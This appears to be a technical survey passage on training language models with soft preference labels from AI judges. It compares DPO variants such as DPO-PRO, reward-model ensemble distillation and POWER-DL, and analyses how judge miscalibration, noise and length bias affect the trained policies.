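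Scores can also be too compressed. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, DPO raised the 8B model's average reward from 5.28 to 5.50, and the trained model's answer scored higher 70.5% of the time. If the gaps between the two models' answers followed a normal distribution, most would be smaller than two thirds of a point. The raw scores would turn those gaps into soft labels below 0.66, so training would treat many real improvements as near-ties.

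In distillation, doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so Sun and colleagues fixed the scale η at 1 and tuned only β. With cross-entropy, η and β have separate effects. For a score gap of 0.5, the loss is lowest when answer 1 has gained 50 units of log-probability relative to answer 2, whether η = 1 and β = 0.01 or η = 10 and β = 0.1. But the soft label is 0.62 with the first settings and 0.993 with the second, so the first loss strongly penalizes a policy that overshoots this gap, while the second behaves almost like DPO.

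The safest order is to fit the scale on pairs with known preferences, as in temperature scaling, and then tune β. The scale then describes how reliable the judge is, and β controls how far the policy moves. Kim and colleagues instead tuned γ for the policy's accuracy on validation pairs. For UltraFeedback, their best values were 2.2 with a 2-billion-parameter policy and 1.1 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so a one-point lead in GPT-4's scores meant a confidence of 0.90 for the smaller policy and 0.75 for the larger. GPT-4's reliability can't depend on which policy is being trained, so at least one of those values must be compensating for something else.

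## Guarding against a wrong soft label

Fitting the scale on labeled pairs makes a judge's confidence right on average, but p can still be badly wrong for a particular pair. The soft-label losses described so far treat p, or the margin behind it, as known, while the methods in this section treat the judge's output, or the label itself, as an estimate that may be wrong. Most of them use pessimism from offline reinforcement learning, which means training for the worst of the possibilities the data leave open. The drawback is that the policy learns less whenever the judge was right.

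### A range around p

Kim and colleagues, who collected the ten-vote labels for the maternal health program, proposed DPO-PRO in October 2025. It replaces p with a range of probabilities and trains against the worst one:

1. Around p, allow every probability t for which (t − p)² ≤ ρ · p(1 − p). The range extends √(ρ · p(1 − p)) to either side and ends at 0 and 1. A larger ρ makes it wider.
2. Find the t that gives the highest loss. The conservative DPO loss is linear in t, so the worst case is always one end of the range. It is the lower end if the policy favors answer 1 and the upper end if it favors answer 2.
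3. Use that t as the target for the gradient step.

The formula takes almost no extra computation. The two terms of the conservative DPO loss differ by exactly h, so unless the range hits 0 or 1, the whole procedure adds a simple penalty on the size of the margin:

−p · log σ(h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−h) + √(ρ · p(1 − p)) · |h|

Here is the effect on the three example pairs, with two of the values of ρ that Kim and colleagues tried:

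| Pair | p | Range at ρ = 0.1 | Stopping h, conservative DPO | Stopping h, ρ = 0.008 | Stopping h, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.88 to 1 | 2.94 | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Leaning | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.68 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

If the range includes 0.5, the penalty outweighs the label and the loss keeps h at zero. At ρ = 0.1 this affects every pair with p below 0.65, and at ρ = 0.008 every pair with p below 0.54. If the judge was right about the leaning pair, the policy learns only about a quarter of the margin it should have.

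When p is a share of n votes, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the range with ρ = 0.1 allows for one standard error if p comes from ten votes. That is a sensible allowance for sampling noise, but it doesn't cover a bias that all ten votes share.

### Two tests of DPO-PRO

On UltraFeedback, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and treated the preferences of the reward model Eurus-7B as the truth. To add noise at rate α, they replaced each probability p with (1 − α)p + α(1 − p). They compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with DrDPO, an earlier method that also guards against shifts in the prompts and answers. The table shows how often each policy's answer beat the preferred answer in the dataset, first according to Eurus and then according to GPT-4o-mini:

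| Training | Eurus, no noise | Eurus, α = 0.3 | Eurus, α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
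| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

With accurate labels, DPO-PRO with the widest range scored about three points lower than DPO. With the narrowest range, it scored 2.8 points higher than DPO when judged by Eurus, which had also supplied the labels, but half a point lower when judged by GPT-4o-mini. At α = 0.3, both competing methods beat every version of DPO-PRO on both measures.

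DPO-PRO does clearly better only at α = 0.6, a strange setting in which every pair's label ends up on the wrong side of 0.5. The Canberra label, for example, falls from 0.95 to 0.41, so it now favors Sydney. All the labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where a ρ of 0.1 holds every margin at zero. DPO-PRO therefore does better because it learns nothing from labels that are wrong on average. This protection is useful, but the method would also learn nothing from weak labels that were right.

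In the health program, the language model turns an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a scoring rule. A simulation then uses the rule to allocate 210 weekly phone calls among 2,100 mothers. The October version of the work trained Llama 3 8B with ρ = 0.1, and GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated outcomes with those of rules from the training data. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With noise at α = 0.3, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%.

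In a later version, Kim and colleagues repeated the test with Phi-3-mini and added a second measure, the reward that each simulated allocation earned under a rule designed by people:

| Training | Reward, no noise | Reward, α = 0.3 | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DrDPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
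| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

DPO-PRO earned more reward than DPO in every row, but the win rates show no clear pattern. Gemini 2.0, a larger general-purpose model, did better than all of them, with a reward of 6,073 and a win rate of 24.8%. It did so by revising its rules over several rounds of simulation, at a much higher cost per rule.

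Oddly, adding noise raised the reward of every trained model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels were already unreliable and that the noise kept the policy from overfitting to them. The formula supports this explanation, because mixing at α = 0.3 turns a unanimous vote of 1 into 0.7, which amounts to label smoothing. Mixing also makes DPO-PRO's penalty nonzero for unanimous votes, where it would otherwise be zero.

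### When the judge is certain

At p = 1 the range shrinks to a single point, so DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO for hard labels. Kim and colleagues present this as a natural way to combine hard-labeled and soft-labeled data, with hard labels treated as ground truth. That seems right for labels from an answer key.

I think DPO-PRO is difficult to justify for hard labels from the same judge. If a judge gives one email a probability of 0.52, DPO-PRO holds the margin at zero. If someone thresholds that probability before saving it, the judge's uncertainty is lost, and DPO-PRO treats the label as certain and pushes the margin up without limit. It also treats a unanimous vote as certain, although a judge that picks an answer 90% of the time will pick it in all ten of ten votes 35% of the time.

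Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a hard label of 1 with 1 − ε when more caution is needed. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the stopping point is h = 1.4 for every pair, the same as with constant label smoothing of 0.195. It is better to set ε to the judge's measured error rate on pairs with known answers.

The range is also narrow for soft labels close to 1, where an overconfident judge does the most damage. Suppose a judge that reasons before its verdict gives the leaning pair 0.99 instead of 0.70. At ρ = 0.1, the range extends down only to 0.96. Extending it to 0.70 would require ρ = 8.5, but that would hold every pair with p below 0.97 at zero. DPO-PRO therefore can't replace calibration, though it can allow for the error that remains after calibration.

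### Several reward models instead of one

The width of a range around p comes from the judge's own confidence. Disagreement between several judges gives a separate estimate of how wrong one of them might be. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced this approach for online training, where the policy's reward was the average score of several reward models, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

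Fisch and colleagues extended their offline distillation loss, which matches h to the judge margin, to guard against the worst case in a set of plausible reward models. For each reward model, they compute how much more reward the policy earns than the reference model. They then look for the policy whose smallest improvement is largest, after the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The set may contain no good reward model if it is too small, but if it is too large, any change to the policy will lower its reward under some model in the set, so the policy will stay where it is.

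If the set of reward models includes all weighted averages of its members, the solution is provably the ordinary RLHF policy for the member whose policy stays closest to the reference model. The proof needs this condition to swap the order of a maximum and a minimum. A set of five separate reward models doesn't meet it. If one scores answer A one point higher than B, another scores B one point higher than A, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, then changing those probabilities lowers the expected reward under one of the two reward models. The safest policy keeps the probabilities equal, but the theorem would give a policy that favors A or B.

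The loss they use in practice is

min over i of (mᵢ − h)², averaged over the batch, + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where mᵢ is the margin from reward model i. For each batch, the policy follows whichever reward model it already matches best. If three reward models give the leaning pair margins of 0.20, 0.85 and 2.00, a policy that starts at h = 0 and sees only this pair will stop near 0.20. This is cautious when the reward models agree on the winner, but it isn't a true worst case. With margins of −0.30 and 0.85, the policy would move toward the wrong answer.

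The last term pulls the policy toward the reference model. It grows when the policy gives little probability to answers that the reference model often generates, so it discourages the policy from moving probability to text outside the data. In the earlier example, distillation alone could leave 96% of the probability on a terrible answer, but adding a weak pull keeps that answer at its original 20%.

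Fisch and colleagues also add the pull to plain DPO, without a reward model. If one estimates the pull from the answers in the dataset and holds the preferred answer's probability fixed, training on each pair stops at σ(h) = 1 − γ/β, so every pair has the same target, as with constant label smoothing.

### The summary-length experiment

To test these methods against a known bias, Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences between summaries, relabeled all the pairs with it, and treated its labels as correct. The longer summary won in 61% of the pairs. The researchers then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. Each label was still correct, but the selection made longer summaries look better or worse than they were.

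The ensemble for each training set had five reward models, each trained on a different subset of that set. The longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time in the five subsets. All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS. The score was the improvement in true reward over the policy before preference training.

| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Result |
|---|---|
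| 20% to 50% | All distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally best |
| 70% and 80% | Distillation from a single reward model was best, and beat DPO and IPO |

Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. Adding the pull to plain DPO gave no advantage over distillation, so the reward model seems to matter more than the pull.

The ensemble helped because some of its members didn't share the training set's bias. When shorter summaries won most of the pairs, the policy most often matched reward models trained on subsets where longer ones won, and the reverse happened when longer summaries won most of the pairs. This helped in the first case because the true reward favored longer summaries. In the second case, the opposing reward models favored shorter ones, which probably explains why a single reward model did better there.

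Fisch and colleagues also built an ensemble from checkpoints saved during one reward model's training, and saw no gain. Checkpoints learn from the same pairs, so they probably share the same bias. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also warns that ensemble members may lack diversity. The successful ensemble was diverse because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and deliberately varied it, which isn't possible for someone who doesn't know the judge's bias. Varying length also limits the training data. If longer summaries win only 20% of 30,000 pairs, a subset in which they win 80% can contain at most 7,500 pairs.

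On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the ensemble did not reduce quality. Its policy beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, about as often as single-model distillation did. Against DPO, it won 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%. The drawback was having to train five reward models and score every answer with each of them.

### Penalizing uncertain answers

An ensemble can also show how uncertain each answer's reward is. Let u₁ and u₂ be the standard deviations of the reward models' scores for the two answers. Subtracting u from each reward and repeating DPO's derivation gives

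−log σ(h + u₁ − u₂)

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derived a loss of this form, and Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*. It is an offset loss that uses uncertainty instead of the score gap to set the offset. If the reward models are unsure about answer 1 but not answer 2, the push weakens. With u₁ = 0.6 and u₂ = 0.1, it starts at 0.38 instead of 0.50. If they are equally unsure about both, the uncertainty terms cancel and the pair trains as in plain DPO, however uncertain the comparison is.

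To avoid this cancellation, Houliston and colleagues multiply each answer's implicit reward by e^(u/τ), where τ controls the strength. At first this strengthens the update on uncertain pairs, although they describe the method as weakening it. A factor of 1.3 on both answers acts like a 30% larger beta, which makes the update stronger than DPO's until h reaches about 1.1 and weaker after that.

The experiment trained GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with five small reward models that picked the preferred answer 67% of the time. The average reward was −0.026 before preference training, −0.001 after DPO, 0.021 with the best additive penalty and 0.099 with the best multiplicative one, each with a standard error of about 0.011. On the 50 prompts where the reward models were least certain, DPO scored −0.271 and the multiplicative version scored between −0.222 and −0.069. This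 evidence is weak because the same reward models supplied both the uncertainty and the scores, and because DPO barely improved on its starting model. The experiment also doesn't show how much harm the penalty does when an uncertain answer is good.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies the additive penalty after training. It assumes that each answer's true reward lies within a radius κ of its estimate, so the worst case is the estimate minus κ. The robust policy is then the DPO policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(−κ/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one, so it needs no retraining. A wrong κ can distort the policy badly. At β = 0.1, a good answer whose radius is 0.5 larger than its rival's becomes about 150 times less likely relative to that rival.

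An answer's radius depends on how often it is compared with others in the data, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If a prompt has only two answers, their radii are equal and the penalty cancels, so the method has an effect only when a prompt has several answers with uneven coverage. In a small simulated grid world that met this condition, its reward was 6.9% higher than DPO's and it violated 73% fewer constraints. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a related reweighting on a language model with 500 million parameters, where accuracy stayed at 0.58.

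*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies with DPO instead of training separate reward models. For each answer, it takes each policy's implicit reward, subtracts that policy's average implicit reward on held-out answers to the same prompt, and uses the lowest result as the worst case.

### Labels that move during training

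*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) addresses a different risk, that a few unlucky labels make a good starting model worse. Its method, POWER-DL, updates the labels during training. For a pair with one recorded label, the target starts at 1. At each step, the target and the policy's preference move toward each other until they meet.

The point where the policy and the label meet depends on k, the policy's speed divided by the label's. In the simplified setting that Rashidinejad and Tian analyze, a policy that starts out indifferent stops at the margin d that satisfies d = k · (1 − σ(d)). The margin is 0.05 for k = 0.1, 0.40 for k = 1, 1.63 for k = 10 and 3.36 for k = 100. A comparison that appears often in the data has a larger k, so the policy learns it, while a rare one hardly changes the policy, even when its label correctly contradicts the starting model. In most preference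 datasets every pair appears once, so k can't be used to separate reliable pairs from unreliable ones unless similar pairs reinforce each other.

The full method also uses a new base loss, POWER, which divides log-probabilities by answer length and adds a term that keeps the preferred answers likely. The experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. "Base" runs trained on existing answer pairs, and "Instruct" runs trained on the starting model's own answers. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

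| Setting | DPO | Conservative DPO | POWER | POWER with moving labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Base | 18.5% | 19.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, Instruct | 40.9% | 42.3% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, Base | 22.5% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 44.2% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

The moving labels added between 2.0 and 3.6 points, and the new base loss accounts for the rest of the lead over DPO. These results show no sign that caution about the labels hurt performance, although the experiments didn't vary how reliable the labels were.

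One could add a judge's confidence to POWER-DL by starting each target at p instead of 1. With k = 10, the margin would stop at 1.43 for the clear pair, 0.58 for the leaning pair and 0.06 for the near-tie. Rashidinejad and Tian didn't test this combination.

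## What miscalibration does to the trained model

The safeguards in the previous section all make the policy learn less when the judge was right, so it helps to know which errors in p do lasting damage. Tuning beta corrects for some errors, but others affect the policy at any setting.

### When every margin is off by the same factor

If the judge's log-odds are all k times too large, a loss that matches h to them stops at h = k · m, where m is the correct margin. The log-ratio gap is then

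k · m / β = m / (β/k)

If the judge's log-odds are k times too large, training at β gives the same gap as training on correct labels at β/k. Multiplying beta by k therefore corrects the error, as temperature scaling would. With k = 2, the judge reports 0.845 for the leaning pair instead of 0.70. At β = 0.1, the policy then stops at a gap of 16.9 instead of 8.5. Raising β to 0.2 brings the gap back to 8.5.

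This argument holds only if k is the same for every pair, the policy can reach every pair's target, and training runs long enough to get there. Real policies often can't reach every target because similar pairs share parameters. Suppose the policy can't distinguish the clear pair from the leaning pair, so it gives both the same margin. With correct labels, conservative DPO settles where σ(h) equals the average label, 0.825, which gives h = 1.55. Doubling the log-odds raises the average label to 0.921 and h to 2.46. Doubling beta then reduces this to the equivalent of 1.23 at the original beta, about a fifth below the correct 1.55. Reward model distillation avoids this problem because doubling both the judge margin and beta multiplies its squared loss by four on every pair, so the same policy still minimizes the loss.

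Besides setting the stopping point, beta changes how strongly each pair affects training. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows that a larger beta strengthens the updates on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order and weakens them on pairs it already separates well. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that the best beta for ordinary DPO depends strongly on how reliable the labels are. Unreliable labels required a large beta, which prevented the large updates that the policy needed.

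The correction needed can also be larger than the usual range of beta allows. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 to 40 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. A single temperature of 20 for all benchmarks cut ECE to between 0.03 and 0.06. Getting the same correction through beta would mean raising it from 0.1 to 2, but the sweep for geometric DPO stopped at 0.5. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures for language models that moderate content and got values from 2.7 to 9.0, so k also varies a lot between models, and a beta that suits one judge may be much too high or too low for another.

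For losses that use 2p − 1 as a weight, beta can't fully absorb even a uniform error, because the weight can't exceed 1. Here is the effect of doubling the log-odds:

| Pair | Correct p | Reported p | Correct weight | Weight used | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 times |
| Leaning | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.7 times |
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.540 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.0 times |

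The clear pair should count 22 times as much as the near-tie between the two emails, but now counts only 12 times as much. In geometric DPO, each pair has an effective β of β(2p − 1), so changing β can correct one pair but not all three. Dividing β by 1.7 restores the leaning pair, but leaves the clear pair at 64% of its intended value and the near-tie at 116%. In confidence-weighted DPO, the weight is outside the logistic function, so changing β doesn't affect it. The damage is modest in both cases, since the pairs stay in the right order of importance.

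### Errors that beta can't remove

If the judge gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.95, the margin has the wrong sign, and no positive beta will reverse it. A larger beta only makes the policy learn less from every pair, whether or not the judge labeled it correctly.

A judge's confidence only helps if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. Soft labels can make confident mistakes more harmful than hard labels do. Suppose a judge prefers the wrong answer with confidence 0.9999, and this pair pushes the policy's parameters in the opposite direction to a group of correctly labeled pairs at 0.70. At the start of training, one correct pair cancels the mistake if the labels are hard. With conservative DPO or a weight of 2p − 1, it takes 2.5 correct pairs, because the mistake pushes with a strength of 0.50 and each correct pair with 0.20. With distillation, the strengths are 9.21 and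 0.85, so it takes about 11.

A bias toward some feature of the answers is harder to notice because most individual labels look reasonable. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. If the preferred answer in the leaning pair is the shorter one, the pair's margin falls from 0.85 to 0.35. Two equally good answers get a margin of 0.5 in favor of the longer one. Someone who sees the policy learning too little from pairs like the leaning one might lower beta until that pair's gap is right again. Beta would have to be about 2.4 times smaller, which would raise the unwanted preference for length from 0.5 to the equivalent of 1.2 at the original beta.

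Removing length bias requires changing the scores themselves. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts the length-related part, using a constant to control how much is removed. It tested the correction both on RewardBench and on policies trained with the corrected scores. RewardBench alone would be a poor test because the shorter answer is correct in 60% of its pairs, so a correction that penalizes length too much could still raise accuracy.

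A judge's calibration can also vary by topic. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a judge that estimates the probability that a single answer is correct. When its uncorrected confidence was above 0.9, the answer was right 94% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but 74% on programming tasks. If that confidence were typically around 0.95, the judge's log-odds would be about right for general knowledge and nearly three times too large for code, so a single beta couldn't correct both.

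A correction fitted on one topic may also worsen calibration on others. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a scale and a shift on mathematics problems, then applied them to four other subjects. This lowered ECE in all four for their own judge, which has a specially trained output layer. But it raised ECE in all four for a version that uses the next-token probabilities of the judge's base language model, including from 0.20 to 0.30 on instruction following. Refitting their own judge's correction with 100 labels for code problems lowered its ECE there from 0.16 to 0.09.

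Even within mathematics, the judge's error can change sign with difficulty. During training on the full set of problems, the judge's average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. A single temperature can't make a judge less confident on hard problems and more confident on the rest. That would require a separate correction for each level of difficulty and a way to tell the levels apart before knowing the answer.

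### Underconfidence

If the judge's log-odds are half what they should be, the targets are too small and, with β fixed, the policy ends up too close to the reference model. Conservative DPO's target on the leaning pair drops from 0.70 to 0.60, and its push at the start of training falls from 0.20 to 0.10. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds of the three plain sentences over the full page by a factor of about 70 instead of 4,800. Halving β restores the intended target, with the same reservations as before.

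Underconfidence matters most where the reference model favors the worse answer. To overcome a 40-unit lead in log-probability at β = 0.1, h has to exceed 4, which requires a label above 0.982. If the judge reports half the true log-odds, the true preference has to be above 0.9997 to produce that label. Overconfidence is less harmful here because it at least gets the order of the two answers right.

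Training also slows under losses that use p as a weight, but by different amounts for different pairs. The weights of the three pairs fall from 0.90, 0.40 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.21 and 0.02, so the clear pair loses 30% of its weight and the other two lose about half. Under DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1, the model would learn nothing from the leaning pair, whose label would now be 0.60.

Order averaging, clamping and compressed reward-model scores all pull labels toward 0.5, even when the judge isn't underconfident. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found a related effect in online reinforcement learning, where more accurate reward models didn't always train better policies. How much a reward model's scores varied across the policy's answers to a prompt also mattered. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy gets little training signal even when the answers are ranked perfectly.

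### Three judges with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical judges each pick the better answer in 75% of pairs. Judge A always reports a confidence of 0.95, and judge B always reports 0.75. Judge C reports 0.95 on half the pairs, where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.55 on the other half, where it is right 55% of the time.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
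| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| AUROC of its confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Target h in conservative DPO | 2.94 | 1.10 | 2.94 or 0.20 |
| Share of total weight on wrong labels, with weight 2p − 1 | 25% | 25% | 9% |

Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but its soft labels are the same as hard labels with a constant smoothing of 0.25. Anyone who knew the judge's error rate could produce them without its confidence scores. Judge A's labels are the same as hard labels with a constant smoothing of 0.05, and multiplying beta by 2.7 gives them the same target gap as judge B's. If p is a weight instead of a label, each judge gives all its pairs the same weight. Confidence-weighted DPO then becomes ordinary DPO with a different learning rate, and geometric DPO becomes ordinary DPO with a different beta.

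Only judge C's confidence can do more than a fixed constant. It weights some labels at 0.90 and others at 0.10, which reduces the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 25% to 9%. Conservative DPO gives the same shares at the start of training, because its push on each pair is half that pair's weight.

Judge C keeps much of this advantage even when it is badly calibrated. If its log-odds were five times too large, it would report confidence of nearly 1 on the first half and 0.73 on the second. Its ECE would rise to 0.12, but wrong labels would still have only 18% of the total weight. For a weighted loss, a badly calibrated judge with good resolution is therefore better than a perfectly calibrated judge with none.

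Temperature scaling could turn judge A into judge B, but not into judge C. In *Safety-Flag*, temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but sending the items with the lowest confidence to a human reviewer would have caught the same errors with or without it.

### What each loss needs from the judge

Every method needs the judge to pick the right winner more often than not. Beyond that, they depend on different properties:

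| Method | What else it depends on | Does tuning a constant correct log-odds that are all k times too large? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with hard labels | Nothing about confidence | Not affected |
| Constant label smoothing | The average error rate | Not affected |
| Robust DPO with one flip rate | The average error rate, and errors that fall at random | Not affected |
| Conservative DPO, cross-entropy RPO | Resolution and calibration | Yes, approximately |
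| Soft IPO | Resolution, and calibration away from 1 | Partly |
| Distillation | Resolution, and accurate margins even near certainty | Yes |
| Weight of 2p − 1 | Mainly resolution | Partly |
| Keeping the most confident share of pairs | Only resolution | Not affected |
| Offset equal to the judge margin | Resolution, and the scale of the margins | Yes, through the offset's own scale |
| DPO-PRO | Resolution, and calibration good enough that the range covers the remaining error | Partly |

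A benchmark that reports only accuracy would give all three example judges the same score. It tests all that hard-label DPO and constant smoothing need, since the error rate used for smoothing is one minus the accuracy. It doesn't test the properties that every method with a separate p for each pair relies on. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models from RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to have higher leaderboard scores, but the correlation was imperfect, so one can't infer a model's calibration from its rank.

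ECE alone isn't enough either, because judge B would get a perfect score. Someone choosing a judge should also compute log loss and AUROC, and break the results down by topic and by difference in length, because a judge that is overconfident about code and underconfident about mathematics could look well calibrated on average.

### Experiments that change only the confidence

The obvious way to test the effect of miscalibration is to vary one judge's confidence while keeping its choice of winners fixed, then train a policy on each version of the labels, tuning beta separately for each. Few experiments come close to this, and those that do usually leave out one step.

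The clamping experiment from 2022 kept the winners, but it removed most of the differences between pairs along with the overconfidence.

The noise tests of DPO-PRO can also test underconfidence, because mixing at α = 0.3 lowers the labels' confidence but keeps every winner and the pairs' order by confidence. With this mixing, plain DPO's win rates fell on UltraFeedback, where the original labels were accurate by definition, but its reward rose in the health program, where the labels came from a prompted judge that was probably overconfident.

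#### The activation-probe study

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026), Galatolo and Beloucif used an unusually simple judge, a linear classifier (called a probe) trained on a language model's internal activations for 500 labeled pairs. The probe then labeled up to 50,000 more pairs for training. Its accuracy ranged from about 58% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data to 80% on Nectar.

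The probe also gives each answer a probability, so one could drop the pairs it is least sure about. Galatolo and Beloucif found that this filtering shrank the dataset faster than it improved the labels, and the share of correct labels barely rose. They therefore kept every pair and didn't train a policy on the filtered data. Filtering failed because the probe lacks resolution, though they describe it as poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling wouldn't have helped, since it would have kept the same pairs. They also found no consistent pattern in the probe's most confident errors that might have suggested another fix.

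A second result in the same study comes close to replacing an overconfident judge with judge B. Galatolo and Beloucif trained Qwen3-0.6B with DPO on the probe's labels for the Helpful and Harmless data, using four values of constant smoothing. The winners were the same each time. They compared each policy with one trained on 50,000 original labels:

| Smoothing | Target | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
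| 0 | 1.00 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 63.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 18.4% | 24.4% | 57.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 24.6% | 42.6% | 32.8% |

The probe was right on about 58% of these pairs, so the last target, 0.60, is close to calibrated. It cut losses nearly in half, but most of the avoided losses became ties, and wins rose by only 7.6 points. The study used only β = 0.1, and a larger β might have had a similar effect. This was also the study's smallest model, and it sometimes produced broken text. Still, the result suggests that lowering the labels' average confidence can help a lot when the judge is barely better than chance, even if its confidence can't separate good labels from bad ones.

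Galatolo and Beloucif also conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels better than DPO. That would make sense, because IPO treats every label as about 0.62. But IPO policies trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels for all five models on both Nectar and UltraFeedback. Something other than noise tolerance must be affecting those runs.

#### Calibrated reward models

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the most careful comparison, though with online reinforcement learning instead of DPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and changed only the reward. Two of the rewards came from the same 27-billion-parameter language model with the same prompt, one through the trained output layer and the other through next-token probabilities. Both had a correction fitted on the same 1,024 labeled answers. The table shows the quality of each reward on the policy's own answers,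 and the trained policy's accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems:

| Reward | ECE | AUROC | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Trained output layer | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | – | – | 76.9% |

Halving the calibration error came with a gain of 1.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, so the data are consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one. Each reward had a single training run, and evaluating the same saved model twice gave scores almost a point apart. The better-calibrated reward also ranked answers slightly better, so even a clearer gain could not be attributed to calibration alone.

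One reason to expect a small effect is that GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, so an error that shifts all of those rewards equally cancels out. The same is true of preference pairs, because adding a constant to both scores leaves the margin unchanged. In this experiment, 57% of the groups also contained only correct or only wrong answers, so a better reward could hardly help there.

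Kim and colleagues, who proposed margin matching, compared reward models trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs with soft and hard labels. They used each one to pick the best of n answers from a fixed model, without training a policy. The MT-Bench score kept improving up to n = 256 with soft labels, but with hard labels it peaked at n = 64 and, for the smaller model, then fell slightly. This would be expected if hard labels had made the reward model too confident about some bad answers, because a larger n makes such an answer more likely to be among the candidates. But the reward models trained on soft labels were also more accurate, scoring 74.6% against 73.3% on RewardBench for the larger model, so this comparison doesn't hold accuracy fixed either.

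#### Small experiments may not detect the harm

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports two null results with DPO. In the first, two ways of filtering judges' labels produced shares of wrong labels that differed by 4.4 points, but the trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies predicted preferences equally well (difference 0.000, 95% interval ±0.013). In the second, a 500-million-parameter policy was trained on 800 pairs, of which 0%, 20%, 30% or 40% had wrong labels that followed a position bias. The differences in accuracy were within statistical uncertainty.

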